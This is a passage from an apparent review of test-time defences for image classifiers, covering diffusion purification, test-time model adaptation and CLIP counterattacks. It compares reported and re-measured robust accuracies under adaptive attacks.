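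t* therefore has to be chosen by experiment. Raising it from 0.075 to 0.1 in DiffPure's CIFAR-10 tests lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% but increased robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT from 77.43% to 81.40%. Lee and Kim found that clean accuracy kept falling as they added noise, while robust accuracy peaked at about 200 steps, twice DiffPure's setting, and then declined.

The best setting also depends on the classifier's task. The DiffPure experiments on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, went up to t* = 0.5. With the usual schedule, this leaves only 28% of the original signal and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.96, so the diffusion model has to redraw much of the face. An eyeglasses classifier still reached 93.77% accuracy on unattacked portraits, while a smile classifier reached 87.62%, down from 89.78% at t* = 0.4.

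"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" describes its method, DiffPure, as independent of the threat model. The diffusion model needs no adversarial images for training, but the CIFAR-10 experiments use a diffusion time t* of 0.1 for the L∞ budget and 0.075 for an L2 budget of 0.5, so a defender has to choose a value before the attack arrives.

### From 71% to 47%

DiffPure's main result on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255, with a WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, reached 65.24% on the same 512 test images. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure reached 71.29%. If these figures had held up, DiffPure would have beaten adversarial training against the type of attack that adversarial training prepares a network for, without changing the classifier.

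The DiffPure paper tried to attack the whole system. Computing the exact gradient normally requires keeping the network's internal values from all 100 reverse steps in memory, which is too much for most graphics cards. The paper instead used the adjoint method, which gets the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process and needs very little memory. With these gradients, it ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for random defences, and reported the lower accuracy.

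The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Lee and Kim replaced it with a surrogate process, in which the attacker computes an ordinary gradient through a shorter version of the repair, then uses the resulting image against the full version. This is possible because a diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in a few large steps or in many small ones. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on the WideResNet-28-10 under each attack. In every case the defence repairs the final image once.

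| Attack | Gradient through the repair | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the static model | None (oblivious attack) | 89.58% |
| BPDA with EOT | Crude approximation | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Surrogate process | 46.84% |

The defence is the same in all six rows. Changing only how PGD gets its gradient lowers robust accuracy by 27.5 points, and switching from AutoAttack to PGD with the better gradient lowers it by another 16.8. Lee and Kim used 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws per step. On the WideResNet-70-16, the same attack left robust accuracy at 51.13%. *ADBM* later computed the full gradient by recomputing the intermediate values instead of storing them, and got 45.83%, close to both results.

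At these levels, DiffPure is less robust than adversarial training. Lee and Kim ran PGD against adversarially trained networks of the same two designs, and the best kept 66.01% and 69.97% accuracy under attack. The DiffPure paper had reported that repair made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but when Lee and Kim combined the two defences, one such classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 69.03% without repair to 58.24% with 100 steps of noise and 52.97% with 200. Adding this kind of repair to an adversarially trained model may therefore require more computation and make the system weaker.

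GDMP, another purifier from 2022, guides the reverse process towards the received image to preserve more of its content. Its results show how badly a weak attack can mislead a designer. Under BPDA, Lee and Kim measured about 75% accuracy with or without guidance. With gradients through the surrogate process, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance by pixel differences, and 6.88% with guidance by structural similarity. Guidance by structural similarity also gave the best clean accuracy, 93.75%. This makes sense, since a process that preserves the received image also preserves the attacker's changes to it.

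Lee and Kim's own purifier repairs each image eight times in a row, with little noise at first and more later, and combines ten such runs. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack with the WideResNet-28-10 was 55.82%, nine points above DiffPure and ten below the best adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it reached 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison. However, they attacked the purifier with only 20 PGD steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, so the three-point lead may not hold under a longer attack.

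### Trying the same image again

All these figures come from a single repair of each finished adversarial image. Because the repair is random, an image that fails to fool the classifier once may succeed the next time. Wang, Fu and colleagues pointed out in *DiffHammer* (2024) that an attacker who needs only one success, for example to log in as somebody else, can submit the same image again.

If each repair of an image has a probability p of ending in a wrong label, the defence survives M attempts with probability (1 − p)^M. If p is 10%, the image will usually pass a single test of robustness, but an attacker who tries ten times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

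Such images are common. When Wang and colleagues repaired attacked images ten times with DiffPure, 46.3% of the images got a mixture of right and wrong labels. They calculate that a single test overstated the robustness over ten attempts by 17.9 points. (The paper prints the two underlying figures, 41.7% for one test and 59.6% for ten attempts, in an order that would make it an understatement, presumably by mistake.)

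They therefore measure worst-case robust accuracy, the share of images for which all ten repairs lead to the correct label. In their own test of DiffPure, repairs of *unattacked* images led to the correct label 90.98% of the time on average, but all ten repairs did so for only 76.56% of images. Some of the failures this measure counts are therefore due to the ordinary unreliability of the repair rather than the attack. An adversarially trained network gives the same answer every time, so its worst-case and single-test accuracies are equal.

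Wang and colleagues also changed the attack. EOT works if one perturbation can defeat most of the random repairs. If some repairs are vulnerable to one change and others to a different one, the average gradient may point towards neither. Their attack runs a batch of repairs, estimates which share a weakness, and gives those more weight. To save time, it sends the weighted gradient back through one representative repair instead of all of them. It gets close to its best result in 10 to 30 iterations. Wang and colleagues report that the accuracy of the defences they tested fell below 30% when the attacker had ten attempts.

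A defender can counter repeated attempts by repairing the image several times and returning the most common label. If p is 10% and the system makes ten independent repairs, six or more fail in about one in 6,800 cases. If a tie also counts as a failure, the rate is about one in 610. Each extra vote requires another run of the diffusion model.

Voting helps only while p is below one half. If the attacker raises p to 60% and all the wrong votes agree, voting gives the wrong label about 63% of the time with ten votes and about 99% of the time with 128. Voting therefore requires the attacker to make failure the usual outcome instead of causing it once, which is harder, but a good attack on an ordinary classifier already does this.

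### What DiffBreak measured

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested both standards. They also looked for faults in the gradients that earlier researchers had used. Like *ADBM*, they kept only the image from each reverse step and recomputed the rest when needed, a technique called checkpointing. It gives exact gradients if the programmer gets every detail right, and they found five problems in existing attacks:

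- Attack programs repaired the copies for EOT one after another, which was so slow that researchers used too few and got noisy gradients. Running the copies in parallel allowed up to 128 on CIFAR-10.
- Rounding could make the recomputed step use a slightly different time from the original step.
- In guided purifiers, whose calculations depend on the random noise, the recomputed step could use different noise. Kassis and colleagues recorded the noise and replayed it.
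- Guidance gives the received image a second route to the output, and earlier programs left this route out of the gradient. Including it requires second derivatives, which the software switches off by default.
- DiffHammer's program used a faulty version of Lee and Kim's surrogate process where it should have used exact gradients.

The fourth problem had the largest effect. MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024, builds its output from pure noise and uses the received image only as guidance, so a program that ignores the guidance has no useful gradient. The originally reported robust accuracy was 92.67% on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet-28-10. With the missing gradients restored and 128 repairs per image, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote and 2.73% in the worst case.

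The corrections lowered DiffPure's measured robustness less than the change of standard did. With one repair per image, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% robust accuracy, compared with 62.11% in another recent study. This is a large drop, but Lee and Kim had already reported similar figures of 46.84% and 51.13% on their two classifiers. Robust accuracy is much lower when the attacker can try more than once.

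The table gives their results for 256 CIFAR-10 images with the WideResNet-70-16, an L∞ budget of 8/255 and ten repairs per image. "Earlier" is the worst-case accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured with the same kind of attack, before the corrections. DiffAttack, the method the 2023 paper is named after, adds a separate loss at each step of the repair.

| Attack | DiffPure, worst case (earlier) | DiffPure, worst case | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, worst case | GDMP, majority vote |
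|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The earlier result used PGD as the standard attack, while the new results use AutoAttack, so the fall from 36.91% to 17.19% cannot be attributed to the corrections alone. The DiffHammer row is a fairer comparison, and accuracy there more than halved.

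Under BPDA, a weak attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 72.27% by majority vote over repeated repairs and 32.81% in the worst case, so the same result could be presented as a success or a failure depending on which number is reported. The majority vote seems the better basis for judging the method, because a careful operator could use it and it does not penalise the method for a single unlucky repair. The worst case is the right standard for a system that repairs once and lets users try again.

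DiffPure still does badly by the more lenient standard. Its accuracy was 39.45%, with an uncertainty of about six points either way because the test used 256 images. In the DiffPure paper's own comparison, a WideResNet-70-16 adversarially trained without extra data kept 66.60% accuracy under AutoAttack.

On ImageNet, at 4/255, Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack for 100 iterations and repaired each image eight times.

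| Classifier | Purifier | Clean, majority vote | Robust, worst case | Robust, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 77.02% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| DeiT-S | DiffPure | 77.34% | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| DeiT-S | GDMP | 75.00% | 20.70% | 32.83% |

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, which introduced DiffPure, had reported accuracy under attack of 44.39% for the WideResNet-50-2 and 43.18% for DeiT-S, a small transformer. It also listed an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 at 39.25%, nearly ten points above DiffPure's accuracy with a vote. DiffPure is more accurate on unattacked images, of which the adversarially trained network classifies only 68.46% correctly, so an operator who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer DiffPure.

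### Does the attack steer the diffusion model?

One argument for diffusion purification is that its output has to look natural. Kassis and colleagues quote the reasoning in its mathematical form. In an ideal purifier, the probability of turning a received image x into a repaired image u is proportional to

p(u) × exp(−α‖u − x‖² / (2(1 − α))),

where p(u) is the probability of u among natural images. Adversarial images are improbable in nature, so they should almost never come out. This does not guarantee the right label, since a natural picture of the wrong animal is also natural. But it led researchers to think of the purifier as a fixed obstacle that an attacker has to get round.

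Kassis and colleagues say that their main theorem refutes this view. Let Q(x) be the probability that the system mislabels x, averaged over all its random repairs. Then

Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | u) × p(u | x) du.

Once the repaired image u is known, the classifier's answer no longer depends on x. The attacker can therefore raise Q only by changing p(u | x), the distribution of images that the purifier produces. The proof then shows that the gradient of Q is

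∇Q(x) = −E[∇ f_y(g(x))],

where g(x) is a random repair, f_y is the classifier's probability for the correct label, and E is the average over the noise. An attacker can estimate this average with EOT. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the standard attack targets the diffusion model and makes it generate adversarial images.

The equations are correct, but they prove less than claimed. They hold for any smooth, random step before a classifier, not just diffusion. The theorem describes the attacker as modifying the diffusion model's parameters, but the attack changes only the network's input, not its weights. The gradient in the second equation also passes through both the classifier and the diffusion model, so it gives no reason to call either one the real target.

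Most importantly, the theorem does not establish how far Q can rise within the attacker's budget. If a purifier replaced every image with the same grey square, both equations would still hold, but the gradient would be zero and no attack could change the output. The evidence that DiffPure is vulnerable comes from the experiments.

According to the theorem, the standard attack already optimises the right objective when it has exact gradients and enough random draws, so an attacker may not need special tricks. The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Against DiffPure with a vote, DiffHammer beat the standard attack by three images out of 256, and against GDMP it did 8.6 points worse. DiffHammer concentrates on the largest group of repairs that share a weakness, which may be large enough for one success in ten but too small to win a vote. DiffAttack was 2.35 points better than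 the standard attack on GDMP, but 9.4 points worse on ImageNet with DeiT-S.

### Where the remaining robustness comes from

An undefended classifier has almost no robust accuracy at these budgets, so 39.45% is a real gain. Kassis and colleagues attribute this gain to the randomness of the repair, because a perturbation has to work for most of the noise the defender might draw. They note that this protection applies only to small pixel-by-pixel changes, and they designed a low-frequency attack that is not limited in this way.

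The DiffPure paper provides evidence for the randomness account. Robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when the reverse process added no fresh noise and the only noise left was that added at the start. But the test used the adjoint method to compute gradients, and poor gradients could have weakened the attack more when the repair was more random.

Lee and Kim made a similar comparison with a stronger attack and only five reverse steps. With 100 steps' worth of noise, accuracy under attack was 44.77% with a random reverse process and 37.15% without one. With 200 steps' worth, it was 50.43% with and 51.29% without. The random process's advantage, nearly 31 points in the earlier comparison, fell to less than eight in the first case and disappeared in the second. Random reverse steps seem to help a little, but they also made DiffPure look more robust than it was. Neither comparison shows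 how much the initial noise contributes, because every version included it.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) accepts that earlier studies overestimated these purifiers and looks for explanations of their robustness in compression and geometry as well as randomness. Compression is a plausible explanation because a repair that sends many slightly different images to nearly the same output discards the differences between them, including some of the attacker's changes. This would give some protection even without randomness. Räber and colleagues' results with image compressors support this explanation. An attacker can still search for changes that the compressor preserves, so compression is at best a partial defence.

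### Newer purifiers and attacks that transfer

*NADD* (2026) proposes amplifying the noise, which faces the same trade-off between removing the attack and losing the picture. The best-supported result so far is the 62.13% accuracy that *AMRM-Pure*'s fine-tuned version kept on CIFAR-10 under the kind of attack that Lee and Kim recommend, well above DiffPure's 46.84%. Worst-case and majority-vote figures would show how much of that accuracy depends on chance in the repair process. *MANI-Pure* used ten-step attacks, which are a much weaker test. Other work uses the same noising and denoising to obtain mathematical guarantees for small perturbations.

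Kassis and colleagues suggest that a future purifier could follow random dynamics that its operator keeps private, so that attackers could not compute useful gradients. Lee and Kim's results cast some doubt on this. They made attacks using either a random or a non-random reverse process, then tested each attack on the other process. The mismatch raised accuracy under attack by at most 3.4 points. With 100 steps' worth of noise, for example, the random version kept 44.77% accuracy under an attack made for it and 46.68% under an attack made for the non-random version.

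The networks are often public too. DiffPure uses published diffusion models for all three of its datasets, so an attacker who guesses which model an operator has downloaded can practise on an exact copy. An attacker who guesses wrong may still succeed, because *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found in 2026 that attacks transfer between related defences, even in its strict transfer setting. A private purifier would therefore have to differ from the public ones in more than its settings.

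## Adapting the model at test time

Model adaptation changes the network at test time and leaves the input image unchanged. The idea comes from research on natural corruptions, such as blur, fog and camera noise, which can badly reduce the accuracy of a model trained on clean images. Like repair, adaptation needs an objective that works without labels.

### Three ways to adapt

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which put each feature on a standard scale. If a feature has the value z, the layer outputs

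γ × (z − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. The simplest kind of adaptation replaces the training averages for μ and σ with values from the current batch of test images. If fog raises a feature by 3 in every image, the new μ also rises by 3, and subtracting it removes the effect.

Tent, a method from 2021, also adjusts γ and β by gradient descent. Its objective is to minimise the entropy of the model's predictions,

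H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of class c. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06, so lowering the entropy makes the model more confident. A model could reach zero entropy by confidently giving every image the same label. Some versions therefore add a term that rewards variety across the batch, and minimise

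(average of H(pᵢ)) − H(average of pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the prediction for image i.

Test-time training uses a self-supervised task instead. During training, the network learns both to classify images and to do a second task, such as rotation prediction, with most of its layers shared between the two. When an image x arrives, the system takes a few gradient steps towards

θ′ = the θ that minimises L_self(θ, x),

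where θ stands for the shared weights and L_self is the loss on the second task. It then classifies x with the new weights. In the masked-autoencoder version, L_self is essentially the loss that DRAM uses, but DRAM lowers it by changing the image instead of the weights.

### Why blur differs from an attack

Croce and colleagues describe test-time optimisation as promising for natural corruptions. Fog, for example, changes all the images in a batch in a similar way. An attacker instead designs perturbations to cause wrong labels and uses a different one for each image, so a batch average captures little of them.

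Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, measured the effect of recomputing only μ and σ. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, this lowered an adversarially trained model's robust accuracy from 43.8% to 41.8%. The same change raised an ordinary model's robust accuracy from 8.8% to 11.7%, at the much smaller budget of 1.5/255.

Minimising entropy has the same weakness as the anti-adversary layer, because it tends to raise the model's confidence in whichever label it already ranks first. This helps if the model still narrowly ranks the right label first for a blurred image, but not if an attack has made it confident in a wrong one.

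### Runtime masking and cleansing

Wu, Yuan and Wu (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing*, proposed a defence, RMC, that retrains the network for each arriving image. Beforehand, the defender makes adversarial versions of the training images and stores them with their correct labels. The CIFAR-10 store has four adversarial images for every clean one. When an image arrives, the system:

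1. finds the 1,024 stored images whose features are closest to those of the new one;
2. fine-tunes the network on them until the loss on a held-back fifth stops falling;
3. classifies the new image with the fine-tuned network;
4. fine-tunes again on ordinary training images, and keeps the resulting weights for the next image.

The stored adversarial images are essential because an attacked picture of a car may have features like a truck's. Its nearest clean neighbours would then be trucks, and training on those alone would reinforce the mistake. Its nearest adversarial neighbours have many different correct labels, so fine-tuning on them should teach the network to ignore the misleading patterns they share.

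RMC raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD from 6.7% to 87.5%, but the attack targeted the network as it was before deployment. When Wu, Yuan and Wu attacked the network after it had adapted to all earlier images, accuracy fell to 14.9%. They considered this attack impractical because the attacker would need to see every user's images and stop new ones from arriving in the meantime.

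RMC also depends partly on which attacks the defender anticipates. When the store contained no images made with the attacker's method, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 63.1% under FGSM and from 88.6% to 66.7% under JSMA. Accuracy hardly changed under three other attacks.

### Dent

Wang, Ju and colleagues turned Tent's objective into a defence called Dent. It adjusts γ and β for each batch of 128 images, then restores the original weights before the next batch. A stronger version, Dent+, gives each image its own γ and β and adds the term that rewards variety. The researchers argue that the defender has the advantage because an attacker must commit to an image before the model adapts to it. Under AutoAttack, Dent+ raised the accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 59.5% to 82.3%.

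In their tests of the basic version of Dent with an adversarially trained model, running AutoAttack directly on Dent left accuracy at 50.4% for an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 53.0% for an L2 budget of 0.5. An oblivious AutoAttack, run on the static model, lowered Dent's accuracy further, to 50.0% and 50.2%, so the direct attack was probably too weak.

### Attacking a model that changes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, call such defences transductive, meaning that the model learns from the same images it has to classify. If Γ(U) is the model that the defence produces from a batch U, the attacker wants the U that maximises

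L(Γ(U), U).

This is difficult because U appears twice. Whenever the attacker changes the images, the model they have to fool changes too. Chen and colleagues' attack works as follows:

1. Perturb the batch to fool the static model.
2. Run the defence on the perturbed batch and save the model it produces.
3. Perturb the original batch again, this time to fool all the models saved so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then submit the batch that did most damage to the model it produced.

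The attacker knows how the defence works but not its random choices. A simpler version of the attack targets only the latest model, but images that fool one model may not fool the next. Images that fool ten related models are more likely to fool an eleventh.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. AutoAttack ran on the defended model for Dent+ and on a static model for the other defences, so the attacks on those defences were oblivious.

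| Defence | Static model | AutoAttack | Strongest attack | Static model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC | Ordinary | 94.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| RMC | Adversarially trained | 77.9% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| Dent+ | Adversarially trained | 80.1% | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| Feature matching | Ordinary | 66.6% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Retraining for each batch | Adversarially trained | 72.1% | 54.1% | 45.3% |

RMC's true robust accuracy could not have been 94.2%, because the same system classified only 93.1% of clean images correctly. With an adversarially trained model, RMC did 4.7 points worse than the model alone. Feature matching, which trains a new network to produce similar features for training images and incoming ones, also failed. Croce and colleagues found similar results when they re-tested SODEF and closed-loop control, two other defences that adapt the model.

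Chen and colleagues tested Dent+ with seven adversarially trained models. Under AutoAttack, Dent+ appeared to gain 21 to 27 points over the static models. Under the strongest attack on each model, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. An attack that ignored the adaptation was enough to show this. It ran PGD 14 times per image on the static model and kept the result with the most confident wrong label. Attacks that took account of the adaptation did hardly any better. That attack's success fits the entropy objective's limited ability to correct confident mistakes.

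Retraining the model for each batch did better. After the attacker has submitted the images, the defender runs adversarial training from scratch with new random choices. The gain of nearly nine points probably comes from keeping the network secret, since the attacker practised on ten similar networks but never saw the one that classified the images. A single adversarially trained network with secret weights might resist this attack equally well until the attacker learned enough by querying it. Retraining also requires a full training run for every batch, which few services could afford.

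In these tests, the attacker had to send the images in their original order. In another test of Dent+, the attacker collected up to 256 images, sorted the adversarial versions by class, and sent them in batches, so each batch contained only some of the ten classes. Dent+ rewards variety in its predictions, which probably pushed some images towards classes that were absent from the batch. All seven models were 2.5 to 7.7 points less robust with Dent+ than without it.

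### One user's images and another user's result

Online services often group images from different users into batches to process them efficiently. At test time, an ordinary network classifies each image separately, so the batching does not affect the labels. If the model adapts to the whole batch, however, one user's images can change another user's labels.

Suppose a batch contains 200 images. On one feature, the clean images average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. An attacker supplies ten of the images, each 20 units above that mean. The batch mean rises by 10 × 20/200 = 1. The standard deviation rises from 2 to

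√(0.95 × 2² + 0.95 × 0.05 × 20²) ≈ 4.8.

With γ at 1 and β at 0, the layer's output for a clean image with a value of 3 falls from 1.5 to about 0.4. For a clean image with a value of 0.5, it falls from 0.25 to about −0.1. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so the second image loses the feature even though the image itself is unchanged.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, used PGD to find malicious images that shift these statistics in the most damaging way. The attacker minimises

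L(f(x_target; θ(B)), wrong label),

where x_target is another user's image, B is the whole batch, θ(B) is the model after adapting to it, and only the attacker's own images in B may change. On ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added corruptions, attackers who controlled 5% of the batch got the target image classified as their chosen wrong label more than 92% of the time. The main attack did not need to know which adaptation method was in use.

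Wang, Ju and colleagues tested Dent on a mix of adversarial and clean images but measured accuracy only on the adversarial ones, so they could not have noticed any loss of accuracy on the clean ones.

Wu, Jia and colleagues suggest starting from an adversarially trained model and blending the training statistics with those of the batch:

μ = w × μ_train + (1 − w) × μ_batch.

With w at 0.5, the attacker in the example shifts the mean by 0.5 instead of 1. But the blend also removes only half the effect of fog. The researchers found that the attack disturbs later layers most, so they also adjusted the statistics there. They report that combining these measures with adversarial training is effective. Adapting to one image at a time would avoid the problem altogether, but they say such methods usually perform worse.

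Their attacker has access to the model's current weights and to other users' images. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) consider this unrealistic in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*. They assume an attacker who knows only the model's initial weights, sees no other user's images, and supplies only part of the stream. This attacker also cannot use ordinary query-based attacks, because every query changes the model.

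This attacker trains a surrogate to imitate the live model's answers, then uses it to make poisoned images. The attacker keeps the features of these images close to those of ordinary images, which helps the damage spread to other users. Against methods like Tent, the attacker uses images designed to produce very uncertain predictions. Some methods ignore uncertain images, so the attacker targets them with images designed to get confident wrong labels.

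Under these conditions, Su and colleagues found adaptation methods more robust than earlier studies had suggested, although their attack still did more damage than previous attacks. They identified four practices that seem to help: ignoring low-confidence predictions, using several altered copies of each image, averaging the weights over time, and randomly restoring some weights to their original values.

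### Changing the model once

An operator can avoid attacks through shared batches by changing the model once, after training, and then leaving it fixed. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, do this by altering only the last layer. That layer gives class c the score β_c · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute and β_c is the list of weights for that class. (These weights are unrelated to the β in batch normalisation.)

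The method computes the features of all the training images and finds the directions along which they vary, which are the eigenvectors uᵢ of their covariance matrix. Each direction has an eigenvalue λᵢ, which measures how strongly the features vary along it. The method scores the direction's importance for class c as

λᵢ × (β_c · uᵢ)²

and keeps the K highest-scoring directions for each class. If U is the matrix of all the directions kept, the new last-layer weights are UUᵀβ.

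Suppose training images typically vary by 0.1 along one direction, where the class weight is 3. This variation changes the score by about 0.3, but an attacker who can move the features by 1 along that direction can change the score by 3. Along a second direction, the images vary by 2 and the weight is 1, so their variation changes the score by about 2, while the same attacker can change it by only 1. The importance scores are 0.09 and 4, so the method favours the second direction, which is more useful and harder to exploit. Singh and colleagues prove that keeping the best directions maximises a lower bound on a measure of robustness, but only for a simplified regression model.

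Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.53% to 60.72% on the same adversarially trained network that Wang, Ju and colleagues used for Dent+'s 82.3% result, while clean accuracy fell from 89.69% to 89.60%. On a CIFAR-100 model, robust accuracy rose by only 0.21 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.65 points. Inference time is unchanged because the network keeps the same size and structure. In the same CIFAR-10 test, SODEF and the anti-adversary layer both slightly lowered robust accuracy.

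The method cannot replace adversarial training. It raised a normally trained network's accuracy under PGD from 1.02% to 4.35%, but reduced its clean accuracy by nearly seven points. Its small gains are still easier to trust than the large ones claimed for Dent and RMC, because the altered network is a static model, the kind AutoAttack was designed to test. Direct attacks also did more damage than oblivious ones, as expected. One adversarially trained network with the altered layer kept 43.29% accuracy under a direct PGD attack and 46.02% under images made against the original network.

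Singh and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which recomputes the directions from the test images. Under oblivious attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the fixed version was 0.5 to 1.5 points more robust on three of four adversarially trained networks, and the adaptive version was 0.8 points more robust on the fourth.

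## Test-time defences for vision-language models

CLIP is the usual test case for defending vision-language models. Its weights are public and many larger systems reuse its image encoder, so an attack on CLIP can also affect those systems.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million images with accompanying text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and training brings the embeddings of matching images and texts close together. To classify an image x, the user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP then gives class k the probability

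exp(cos(f(x), t_k)/T) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x), t_j)/T),

where f(x) is the image's embedding, t_k is the embedding of the description of class k, and T is a constant, typically 0.01. Dividing by such a small number magnifies small differences. If the image's similarity is 0.30 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog", the odds are e⁵, or about 148 to 1, in favour of the cat. An attacker who swaps the two similarities makes CLIP just as sure of the dog.

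A vision-language model can classify images into any list of classes the user chooses without being trained on them, which is called zero-shot classification. Adversarial training puts this ability at risk because it has to use a particular dataset. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) used a method called TeCoA to adversarially fine-tune CLIP on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Clean accuracy on TinyImageNet rose from 57.64% to 70.86%, but average clean accuracy on 16 other datasets fell from 61.51% to 40.25%. They found that fine-tuning had made the encoder far less sensitive to small changes in pixel values, which makes attacks less effective but probably also makes the encoder miss details that distinguish classes.

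### The test-time counterattack

Xing and colleagues propose a defence that leaves CLIP's weights alone, the test-time counterattack (TTC). It relies on an observation they call false stability: a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image *less* than that of a clean one. For each incoming image, TTC works as follows:

1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 to each pixel value, and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length, τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
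2. If τ is 0.2 or more, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise still on it.
3. If τ is below 0.2, take a few PGD steps to find the change δ, of at most 4/255 per value, that maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.
4. Average the starting noise and the changes found at each step, with more weight on later steps, then add the result to the image and classify it.

With two steps, the weights on the starting noise, the first step and the second step are about 2%, 12% and 87%.

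Xing and colleagues attribute false stability to the path that PGD takes. The attack follows the directions in which the embedding changes fastest, so they argue that it ends at a point where noise spread evenly over all directions has little effect. This doesn't quite follow, because the embedding can still change quickly around that point. False stability also depends on the strength of the noise, as stronger noise moves the embeddings of attacked images disproportionately far.

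The counterattack pushes the image away from its current embedding but has no information about where the right one is. This hardly matters on a dataset with two classes, because any move away from the wrong label leads to the right one. One of the 16 datasets, the medical image collection PCAM, has two classes. At a budget of 4/255, TTC's robust accuracy on PCAM was 47.39%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its average over the other 15 datasets was 18.9%.

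The table shows averages over all 16 datasets. The attack was 10-step PGD with an L∞ budget against ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP. TTC used two steps against the smaller budget and five against the larger one. PMG-AFT, another kind of adversarial fine-tuning, used the same budget in training as the attacker. Where these settings affect clean accuracy, the figure in brackets is for the larger budget.

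| Defence | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
| Random noise only | 61.61% | 3.86% | 0.06% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 57.35% | 12.01% | 0.53% |
| HD | 56.62% | 13.81% | 1.19% |
| Combining nine altered copies | 61.79% | 33.28% | 7.79% |
| TTC | 59.75% (55.99%) | 39.17% | 20.63% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30% (37.58%) | 28.76% | 10.70% |

TTC has the highest robust accuracy at both budgets and loses much less clean accuracy than fine-tuning. But the comparison favours TTC, as it did DRAM, because the attacker knew all the weights of the fine-tuned model and nothing about TTC. When Xing and colleagues added TTC to already fine-tuned models, robust accuracy at 1/255 rose by only about two points with PMG-AFT, but by nearly 14 with FARE, a milder kind of fine-tuning that had left the encoder more sensitive.

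A practical weakness is that the defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing the attacker's budget. Countering small attacks takes fewer than three steps on most datasets, and more steps can damage the image. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 59.69% to 49.39% with two steps and to 34.00% with five. The supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) attributes the loss to unusually low values of τ on clean ImageNet images, which cause TTC to counterattack many of them unnecessarily.

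A higher threshold misses fewer attacked images but lowers accuracy on clean ones. At 0.05, average robust accuracy at 1/255 was 4.56%, barely better than with random noise alone. At 0.4 it was 44.52%, but clean accuracy fell to 47.75%. The usual threshold of 0.2 misses many attacked images. On CIFAR-10, raising it to 0.4 increased robust accuracy from 28.75% to 52.36%. Li and colleagues, who proposed the padding detector, also report that TTC's measurement detects attacks poorly and generalises badly to other datasets and versions of CLIP.

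### Tuning the prompts for each image

A second group of defences adjusts the text side of CLIP. In prompt tuning, part of each class description is a set of numbers that an optimiser can change, instead of ordinary words. Test-time prompt tuning makes several altered copies, or views, of the incoming image and changes those numbers until CLIP's average prediction is confident. It does this by minimising the entropy of the average, which splits into two parts:

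H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + average of KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄).

Here pᵢ is the prediction for view i, p̄ is the average prediction, and the KL divergence measures how much one prediction differs from another. The first term is low when the prediction for each view is confident, and the second is low when the views agree.

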